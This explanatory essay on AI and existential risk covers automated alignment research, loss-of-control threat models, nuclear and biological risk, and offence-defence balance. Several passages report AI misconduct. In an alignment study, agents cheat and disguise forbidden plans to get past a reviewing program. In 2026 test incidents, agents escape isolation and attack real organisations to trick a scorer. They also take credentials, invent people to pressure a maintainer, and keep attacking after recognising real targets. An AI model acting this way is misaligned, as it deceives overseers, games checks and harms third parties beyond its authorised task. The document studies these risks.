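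In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well current models can do such work. Two of the three were affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they used. They chose ten known faults, including deception, power-seeking, unsupported claims and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared the results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a run could last up to 48 hours. The agents weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's answers.

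A separate program scored each method on three to five safety tests. For each test, it measured how far the method had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, so an improvement from 40% to 70% counted as half. The program then took the geometric mean across the tests, which meant that a method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on just one of them. It also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

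For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they beat the untrained model in nearly all the open-ended audits, in which another AI tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. This makes it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to pass their own tests. But the faults didn't disappear. In trials on sycophancy, for example, the complete system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

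The comparison with people is less convincing. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for fixing one of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven faults that the researchers covered, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison. The agents could still be very useful even if a person with the same number of attempts would beat them, because they cost about $4 an hour in computing fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

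Some agents also cheated. Monitors found violations in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck, but in eight cases it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that others might.

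In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. It's encouraging that a weaker model could help align a stronger one, but the two were very close in ability, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

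All of this work was on faults that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the most important judgements in alignment involve problems researchers don't yet know how to measure. Developers can't safely release a dangerous system to see whether it would attack them, so they have to infer its behaviour from indirect tests. Bowkis and colleagues worry that AI systems doing alignment research could, without intending to deceive anyone, produce a persuasive but false case that such a system is safe. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people miss.

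Combining the evidence is also hard. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. The chance that the model passes all five is 1 in 100,000 if the tests' errors are independent, but 10% if the tests all share the same blind spot. If the researchers are AIs copied from one model, they are rather likely to share blind spots. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but here it might come to light only through a catastrophe.

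The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that automation is dangerous where human judgement is unreliable. Automated research can probably reduce many familiar faults soon. The step most likely to fail is inferring from good test results that a much more capable system is safe.

### Getting the protective tools first

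Companies will build many useful tools anyway, so extra effort on protective AI might bring the most profitable ones forward by only weeks or months. It could bring tools with little commercial appeal forward by many months or even years, though Forethought accepts that nobody is likely to speed up an important tool by decades.

Developing a protective technology a few months sooner could mean that it arrives before the danger it guards against. Suppose AI that helps people make dangerous viruses appears in January, and a reliable screening system in July. If the risk without screening is 2% a year, the six-month gap carries a risk of about 1%. Developers could remove that risk by finishing the screening system seven months sooner, even though both technologies would exist by the end of the year either way.

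Forethought suggests collecting specialised training data, building software that helps existing models with a particular task, reserving computing power for protective work, and making tools easier to adopt. One group can do most of this without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually takes broad agreement. But a screening system protects nobody until suppliers install it, so people who speed up the development of protective tools also have to speed up their adoption. They must avoid speeding up dangerous kinds of AI too.

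### Would superintelligence end the remaining dangers?

Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could eliminate or greatly reduce the dangers humanity already faces. It could cure diseases, advise on the consequences of major decisions, help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons.

The claim is most plausible for dangers that persist because nobody knows how to remove them, such as Alzheimer's disease or a supervolcano, and weaker for those that powerful people choose to keep. A superintelligence could deal with dangers of the second kind by persuading these people, which works only if they listen, or by overruling them. Overruling them would avoid the weak steps in every channel, since the system could enforce treaties and distribute vaccines itself. But humanity would then depend completely on the system's alignment, and could permanently lose control if it were misaligned.

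Nuclear weapons are the hardest danger to protect against, and some people cite them as a reason to build advanced AI quickly. They argue that humanity has been lucky to survive since 1945 and can't count on that continuing. For a while trade, education and contact between elites seemed to be making war less likely, but since the mid-2010s more autocratic leaders and renewed conflict have undone some of that progress. They think an AI with better foresight than any government, and no national interest of its own, might be the most promising way to prevent nuclear war.

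This argument depends on the AI being impartial, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. A delay might also add little nuclear risk. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, and the nuclear specialists put it at 8%. Spread evenly over the period, those estimates come to about half a percentage point and one percentage point per decade, respectively. On those figures, waiting ten years to build superintelligence would be worthwhile if the extra research lowered the risk from AI by more than one percentage point, even if superintelligence would have ended the nuclear danger immediately. If nuclear war is far more likely than these forecasters think, the research would have to lower the risk from AI by more to justify the wait.

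## What new dangers does AI add, and which old ones does it worsen?

In the break-even calculation, *A* is the risk that AI itself creates. It includes losing control of a misaligned system, which can't happen without AI, and most of the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power permanently. Nuclear war, pandemics, cyberattacks and climate change would threaten people even without AI, so any danger AI adds to them counts towards *m*.

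### Losing control of AI

The usual argument for this danger relies on two claims that Bostrom popularised and that *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) summarises. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its final goals, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as getting resources and avoiding shutdown. For example, turning off a system that is trying to make as many paperclips as possible, or one that is trying to prove a theorem, would stop it from achieving its goal, so either would have a reason to resist people even if it didn't hate them.

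A catastrophe would then take several steps:

1. Developers build a very capable system whose goal differs from the one they intended.
2. The system works out that more computing power, money or access would help it, and that human interference would get in its way.
3. It gains these things, either because people hand them over or because it takes them.
4. Each gain makes the next one easier, and the system's power grows faster than people can respond.
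5. People permanently lose the ability to correct it or shut it down.

If each of the five steps has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3%. If each has a 90% chance, the total is 59%. Two people can therefore find every step plausible and still give very different estimates of the risk, which may partly explain why published values of *A* vary so much.

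### Seizing permanent power

Dictators have always needed soldiers, police, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI could remove that check. It could monitor far more people than human informers can, then do the work of the police and the civil service, and finally run so much of the economy that the rulers no longer need the public's labour or taxes. A general strike would then pose no threat to the regime, which might last indefinitely.

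The evidence so far mostly concerns surveillance. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, cite research that found AI surveillance spreading in every major region of the world, in advanced democracies as well as closed autocracies. They argue that this raises the possibility of a lasting repressive regime, which would count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, but they don't estimate how likely it is. They also worry about the power of technology companies. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. This was hard bargaining that ended in an agreement, so it is weak evidence on whether a company could take over a country.

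Better alignment wouldn't remove this danger. A perfectly obedient system would carry out orders that many soldiers would refuse. Alignment research could therefore even help a would-be dictator, unless there are also limits on who can give the system orders.

### How present AI can worsen old dangers

AI doesn't have to be very advanced to make other catastrophes more likely. In a paper written before ChatGPT came out, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that effects of AI that researchers had already documented could act as what Ord calls "existential risk factors". A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, even if it isn't a catastrophe itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might lead countries to use nuclear weapons or develop deadlier ones.

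AI can worsen existing dangers through social media. Recommender systems, the programs that choose what each user sees, favour posts that keep people online, which are often posts that make them angry. This makes people more polarised and exposes them to more false claims. During a pandemic, more of them then refuse vaccines or ignore quarantines, and politicians who can't compromise find it harder to pass laws to deal with this or any other danger.

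Another path is an arms race. Governments that fear falling behind in AI spend money and attention on catching up, cooperate less with their rivals and feel pressure to skip safety work. This would raise the risk of war and of losing control of a later, more powerful system, so present AI can add to *A* as well as to *m*. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also mention the emissions from training AI models and the help AI might give to people designing pathogens. They expect AI to have little effect on natural hazards such as asteroids, beyond making society worse at responding to dangers in general.

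Their paper shows that such paths exist, but not how much risk they add. It also deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits, so we can't conclude from it whether AI makes the old dangers worse on balance. It does draw attention to an easily overlooked kind of harm, a factor that makes many dangers slightly worse at once. If the risk from everything other than AI is 8%, as the tournament's experts estimated for global catastrophes, a factor that makes all of it a tenth worse adds 0.8 percentage points, while doubling a single danger of 0.1% adds only 0.1 points. Political polarisation could therefore add more risk than a new weapon, because it weakens the response to every danger.

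### Sudden and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh goes further and argues that such harms could together cause an existential catastrophe. In this "accumulative" catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. A "decisive" catastrophe is instead a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, that destroys humanity or its prospects.

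Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which problems that might each have been manageable on their own occur together. Fake videos and propaganda have made it nearly impossible to agree on what is true, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the authorities riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while each government is busy with its own crisis.

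The danger could grow even if shocks became no more frequent. Suppose a serious shock has a 10% chance of happening each year, and at first only 0.1% of such shocks would cause society to collapse. The yearly chance of collapse is then 0.01%. If AI-driven disruption makes society more fragile, so that the share of shocks causing collapse doubles every five years, that share reaches 6.4% after 30 years and the yearly chance of collapse reaches 0.64%. Someone who looked only for a dangerous AI system might never find one. The collapse might be recorded as a war or a blackout, with AI's part in it hard to measure.

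One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its prospects for good. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, so a failure in one place can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 showed. This explains why a collapse might spread, but not why it would be permanent. Survivors with libraries and farmland might rebuild within a few centuries. The argument is stronger if it is read as a weaker claim about global catastrophes, which Kasirzadeh allows, since a collapse of food supplies and hospitals could kill a tenth of humanity even if the survivors eventually recovered.

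Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and simulations. That is fair, but until researchers have built and tested those simulations, the accumulative hypothesis gives no estimate of how much danger AI adds.

### Nuclear war

AI could make nuclear war more or less likely, depending on how governments use it. One possible use is early warning. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. An AI that compared data from satellites, radar and other sensors might catch such an error within seconds, leaving leaders more of the roughly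 30 minutes a long-range missile takes to arrive. But nobody can train or test such a system on data from a real nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one.

Fewer false alarms would make accidental war less likely only if leaders didn't start to trust the remaining alarms too much. Suppose a warning system gives one serious false alarm per decade, and leaders would launch in response to 0.1% of them. The chance of an accidental war is then 0.01% a year. If an AI cuts false alarms to one per century, but leaders trust it so much that they would launch in response to 2% of them, the chance doubles to 0.02% a year.

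The same problem affects decision support, where AI summarises the situation and suggests what to do. It could remind a frightened president of innocent explanations for an alarm, but it could also present a guess with unjustified confidence to someone with ten minutes to decide and no time to question it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that such an accident is more likely with flawed, fairly unintelligent AI than with superintelligence. They think nearly everyone can agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. That rule would be valuable, but it would give less protection if the person in charge saw only what an AI had selected.

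AI could also help find hidden nuclear weapons. Countries put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that some would survive a surprise attack and could strike back. An enemy who could find them all might be tempted to strike first. The table shows the chance of finding every submarine, assuming the attacker finds each one independently.

| Chance of finding each submarine | One at sea | Five at sea | Ten at sea |
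|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Moderate improvements in tracking hardly threaten a country with ten submarines at sea, because one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. They matter much more to Britain, which guarantees only one on patrol at any time. Even before the technology works, a government that wrongly believes its rival can find its submarines might build more weapons, or plan to launch at the first warning, which would make false alarms more dangerous.

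AI that finds launchers in satellite images could also help inspectors count them and show that nobody is breaking a treaty. Inspectors don't need to know where each launcher is right now, as an attacker would, so countries could agree to share images only after a delay. But they would have to trust each other not to run the same software on live images.

Verification also needs rivals to agree, while any government can improve its tracking or speed up its decisions alone. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen fear that an AI race between two nuclear powers could turn into a military one and make a first strike more likely. So if governments do nothing to coordinate, AI will probably raise the nuclear danger before it does anything to lower it. Nobody knows how large either effect would be, and the nuclear specialists' estimate of an 8% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 doesn't separate out AI's contribution.

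### Unauthorised attacks in 2026

There is now some direct evidence for loss of control. In 2026, AI agents attacked real people and organisations during tests, although nobody had told them to. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. The testers had given the agents hacking challenges to find out how much harm they could do.

OpenAI describes the largest case in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July, its agents broke out of an environment designed to keep them off the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They identified about 1,200 agents that had sent a total of 70,000 messages, and about 700 that took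 part in the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) initially said that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. They gained nothing by this, because the scorer that OpenAI used didn't check how they had got their answers. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to gain access and collect passwords that might be useful to the group. This looks like a small example of instrumental convergence, since access is useful for almost any goal.

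The agents took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, although the company was still checking whether the breach had affected customers or partners. The agents also used four accounts on other services. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards and let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, 93% were among the 198.

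A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't know how significant these findings were. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with help from its own AI, and then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

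After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies six runs in which Claude models broke into three organisations in total. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used what the software collected to get into a security company. The third organisation lost control of an application. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access. It had also turned off the filters that normally block misuse.

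The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and kept attacking. Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic attributes the failure more to operations than to alignment, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. The false information in the prompt supports this view, but it doesn't excuse Opus 4.7 for carrying on when it knew its target was real.

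The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem a few days later. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained attempt to put malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Some prompts also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits, but it misbehaved in some runs without that error.

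A second testing organisation reported more cases on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior", after the genies in stories who grant a wish literally and ignore everything the wisher forgot to rule out.

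### The sceptics' case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society about as gradually as electricity did. Inventions can come quickly, but organisations take decades to adapt to them, especially where mistakes can be fatal. This delay leaves time to control AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. They doubt the paperclip story because a system that misunderstood its instructions so badly would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They worry more about accidents, misuse and gradual harms such as inequality and declining trust.

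Richards and colleagues accept that a rogue superintelligence could in principle kill everyone, but consider it extremely unlikely. AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips and maintain power stations, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep us alive. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, and each major step towards that would give people a chance to intervene. They also argue that governments and researchers have limited attention, so if they make extinction a global priority, they may neglect the harm people already suffer from surveillance, disinformation and AI's effect on workers.

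The 2026 incidents support part of this case. The agents did limited damage, they controlled no factories or power stations, and people stopped them within days or weeks. Ordinary precautions helped, such as a maintainer reading the code before accepting it. The conditions were also unusual. The programmer Simon Willison found AISI's result "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had open internet access and no filters (Willison). Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did.

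For the same reason, nobody can use these tests to calculate how often AI misbehaves in ordinary use. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its AISI runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in about one of every 23,500 runs it reviewed. Neither figure applies to everyday chatbot requests, such as planning a holiday. The figures differ partly because AISI used one very hard challenge and counted attempts as well as successes, while Anthropic searched a huge variety of runs for real breaches.

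But the tests show that current systems can take harmful actions nobody requested, sometimes after recognising that those actions might be off limits. One OpenAI agent described the attack on Hugging Face in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", and others continued the attack. Safeguards missing from the tests may also be missing elsewhere. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to have similar capabilities soon, and people who run a model on their own computers can often remove its filters.

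The incidents are harder to reconcile with the sceptics' confidence in checkpoints, which work only if people notice that they have reached them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to withhold power from unreliable systems, but OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had given them. OpenAI had isolated its agents, and its staff saw warning signs weeks in advance, yet it didn't realise what was happening until after another company had announced the attack. The incidents don't refute Richards and colleagues' argument about extinction, because building a fully automated economy would be much harder to miss than messages between programs, but they do weaken any claim that people will reliably notice the earlier steps.

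The agents in these tests showed the first three of the five steps to losing control: they pursued a goal that their developers didn't intend, looked for useful access and gained some of it. They came nowhere near the last two, which are growing faster than people can respond and escaping control permanently. Anyone who thought the first three steps very unlikely should now raise their estimate of *A*, but there is less reason to do so for someone whose doubts concern the last two.

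The incidents also make the complaint about distraction less convincing. An agent that deceives a software maintainer does harm now and is also an early form of the behaviour that people worried about extinction fear. Better monitoring and containment would help with both. Richards and colleagues themselves favour research on manipulative behaviour that emerges without engineers intending it. The conflict over priorities remains for problems that such work doesn't address, including job losses and surveillance by governments whose AI does exactly what they ask.

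## When does a technology available to everyone favour defenders?

If open-source models match the hacking abilities of OpenAI's agents, both criminals and the people who protect hospitals and banks will have them. Which side gains more depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to do harm compared with how much a defender must spend to prevent it.

The idea that a technology can favour attackers or defenders comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces defending it. If an invader needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this ratio can change for the same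 technology, depending on how much the two sides invest.

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. As both sides gain resources, attackers benefit at first by exploiting gaps in the defences, but eventually defenders have enough to close them all. For example, invaders can go round a wall that covers half a border, so a complete wall would be worth far more than twice as much. France didn't extend the Maginot Line, its chain of forts, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany took advantage of the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done considerably better.

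### A program with 100 flaws

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. The defender immediately repairs every flaw they find. The attacker can use a flaw only if they find it and the defender misses it, so the expected number of usable flaws is:

100*p*(1 − *p*)

| Chance of finding each flaw (*p*) | Expected usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
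|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |

If better tools raise *p* from 0.1 to 0.5, the attacker has almost three times as many usable flaws, even though the defender's tools improved just as much. Above 0.5, progress helps the defender, but *p* has to pass 0.9 before the defender is better off than at the start.

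Defenders also gain little from weak tools. At *p* = 0.1, the attacker finds ten flaws and the defender's work removes only one of them. The security researcher Eric Rescorla has argued that attackers rarely find the same flaws as defenders, so hunting for flaws does little to stop them. His conclusion holds in the model when *p* is low, but at *p* = 0.99 the defender removes 98 of the 99 flaws that the attacker finds.

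This favourable result assumes a fixed number of flaws, equally good tools for both sides and instant repair. If AI also helps programmers write ten times as much code with the same density of flaws, the program has 1,000 flaws. At *p* = 0.9 the attacker can then use 90 of them, ten times as many as when the tools were weak and the program was small. Defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them.

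The assumption that the two sides search independently is probably too pessimistic, because they will tend to find the same flaws if both use the same AI. If their discoveries have a correlation of *r*, the expected number of usable flaws falls to 100*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). At *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.8, that is 5 instead of 25. A tool available to everyone therefore has one advantage over a secret tool, because defenders can run it on their own systems and find the flaws an attacker would probably find.

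Some contests may never reach the stage where defenders can close every gap. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. About 4% of the missiles get through, so 4 get through if the attacker fires 100, and 40 if it fires 1,000. The attacker keeps gaining as both sides add weapons in the same proportion. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever launch enough interceptors to form a solid wall, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

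### What gives one side an advantage

Attackers and defenders do different jobs, so the same tool may help one more than the other. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that favour attackers and nine that favour defenders.

The most familiar argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one success. Lohn imagines a weak AI that finds 1,000 ways to attack a system, while a stronger AI has already blocked a million. The attacker may get in if the stronger AI missed even one of the 1,000, but otherwise fails. Many attacks also have to pass several barriers. At *p* = 0.99, an attacker has a 63% chance of finding a usable flaw in one program, but only a 25% chance of finding one in each of three similar programs.

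Slow installation may be a greater problem for defenders. Let *u* be the share of machines whose owners install each fix. The expected number of flaws that an attacker can use against an average machine is then:

100*p*(1 − *pu*)

At *p* = 0.999, 0.1 usable flaws remain if every machine is repaired instantly, and 20 remain if only 80% of machines get the fixes. If fewer than half get them, the number of usable flaws keeps rising as *p* rises, so better tools never begin to favour defenders. Much of the web may have been in that position, since 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions.

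Defenders often have good reasons to be slow. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights. A hospital can't risk its computers failing during surgery, so it has to test a patch before installing it and perhaps get a manager's approval. Criminals rarely care whether their software crashes someone else's machine, so they can skip such tests. AI could speed up a hospital's testing, but it won't help much if the delay is in getting approval.

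Defenders also have advantages. They can disconnect important machines from the internet and keep backups. They can inspect their own code with as much computing power as they can afford, whereas an intruder doing the same inside the network might be noticed. This advantage in inspecting code is smaller for open-source software, which anyone can study on their own computers. Defenders can also redesign a program to remove whole classes of flaws, and in some cases prove mathematically that it is secure.

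Defenders also benefit from getting the best tools first. If they can find 90% of flaws while attackers can still find only 10%, the expected number of usable flaws is one. It rises to nine when attackers get the same tools, but by then the fixes have had time to spread. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Lohn works, concludes that if defenders keep up with the discovery of new flaws, they could gain more from AI than attackers do, but it calls that advantage "far from guaranteed".

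### Bodies are harder to patch

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their reasoning suggests that biology could favour attackers for much longer than software does. A company can correct a software flaw once and send the fix to a billion machines overnight, but health workers have to vaccinate people one by one, and a vaccine may protect against only one pathogen and its close relatives. Defenders also can't work through a short list of possible pathogens, because viruses mutate and people might design new ones.

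Designing a vaccine in an afternoon wouldn't be enough if distributing it took three months, because the disease would keep spreading in the meantime. If infections doubled every three days without slowing, eight cases would become more than eight billion in 90 days. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid each other, but they can still spread widely in three months.

Air filters are closer to a redesigned program, because they can remove many kinds of airborne pathogen before anyone has identified them. If enough buildings had them, defenders might close most of the gaps for airborne diseases. Attackers also face obstacles in biology that they don't face in software, since they need materials and laboratory skills as well as information. These obstacles could delay an attack, but they don't speed recovery from one.

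### Has the balance ever shifted for long?

Some people think fears about AI ignore how stable the balance between attack and defence has been. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The share of people who die in wars has risen and fallen since 1400 without a clear long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to missiles. Lieber (*Grasping the Technological Peace*, 2000) examined railways, the revolution in artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons, and concluded that technology only occasionally favours attack or defence.

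Adaptation may explain the stability. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* gives the example of small drones that could assassinate a president. A president's death would do great harm, and security services will pay for any protection that costs less than that harm. The drones are therefore likely to lead to more spending on protection but few extra deaths. Attackers usually have to protect themselves as well, so they have a reason to develop defences against their own inventions.

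But war deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence. Defence was strong for much of the First World War, and the long stalemate killed millions. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defence has a strong advantage. They do worse when attack has a moderate advantage than when it has a large one, because they spend heavily on deterrence and any wars are large. Making attack easier could therefore raise or lower the number of deaths. Averages can also hide changes in the kind of violence people face. *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities* finds that growing deaths from wars and atrocities offset much of the long decline in everyday violence.

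Encryption is a reassuring counterexample to the claim of stability. Governments used to break many of their rivals' codes, but today anyone can download free software with encryption that no government is known to be able to break directly. Spies have to get around it, for instance by stealing a password.

Even a brief shift in the balance toward attackers can do permanent harm, because people whose society has been conquered gain nothing if the balance later recovers. The historical record also has the same survivorship bias as our long record of surviving natural extinction risks. The argument that attackers must protect themselves fails for people who are willing to die, or for a misaligned AI that can't catch the disease it releases. History is a good reason to doubt that any particular new weapon will be a disaster, but it is a weaker reason to assume that none ever will be.

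### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if protection came too late or proved impossible. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck. Once a ball is drawn, humanity cannot put it back.

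His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade.

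Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Kind | What makes disaster likely | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause devastation | The country that launches its nuclear missiles first escapes almost unharmed |
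| Type 2b | Many people each gain by doing slight damage that adds up | The same greenhouse gas emissions warm the planet by 15°C or more |
| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the Earth |

Technologies can have hidden dangers. In 1954 American scientists expected a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't contribute. Earlier scientists had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

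AI could contribute to several of these vulnerabilities. It might give individuals the knowledge to cause mass destruction, or help a country find its rival's submarines. Bostrom also suggests that a race to build superintelligence could be a Type 2a vulnerability, if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

Type 1 is difficult to guard against because the world has so many people. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, there would be 8,000 of them worldwide, and stopping 99.9% would still leave eight. If each of those eight destroyed a city, it would be a terrible disaster, but civilisation might survive. If the weapon were a pathogen that could kill billions, a single attacker could be enough to end civilisation.

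Persuading most of these people to change their minds would help little. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anywhere from one to 100,000, and is equally likely to fall in each of the five tenfold steps between them. Halving the number of would-be attackers covers only 0.3 of those five steps, so it lowers the risk by at most about 6%. Bostrom gives a similar estimate of 5% to 10%.

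He also rejects a complete halt to technology, because he thinks that would itself be an existential catastrophe. Slowing particular dangerous inventions could give society more time to prepare, but wouldn't be enough if no adequate defence was ever found. He concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require extremely effective policing to stop individuals and strong global governance to stop states.

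### Surveillance as protection and as danger

The policing Bostrom describes would come close to total surveillance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, it alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of global economic output.

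As with laboratory orders, most alarms would be false. If the system wrongly flagged 0.01% of 8 billion people, it would put 800,000 innocent people under suspicion, or 100 for each of the 8,000 dangerous people. Officers could clear many of them by looking at the recordings, but they would be under pressure to be cautious. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, many people would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

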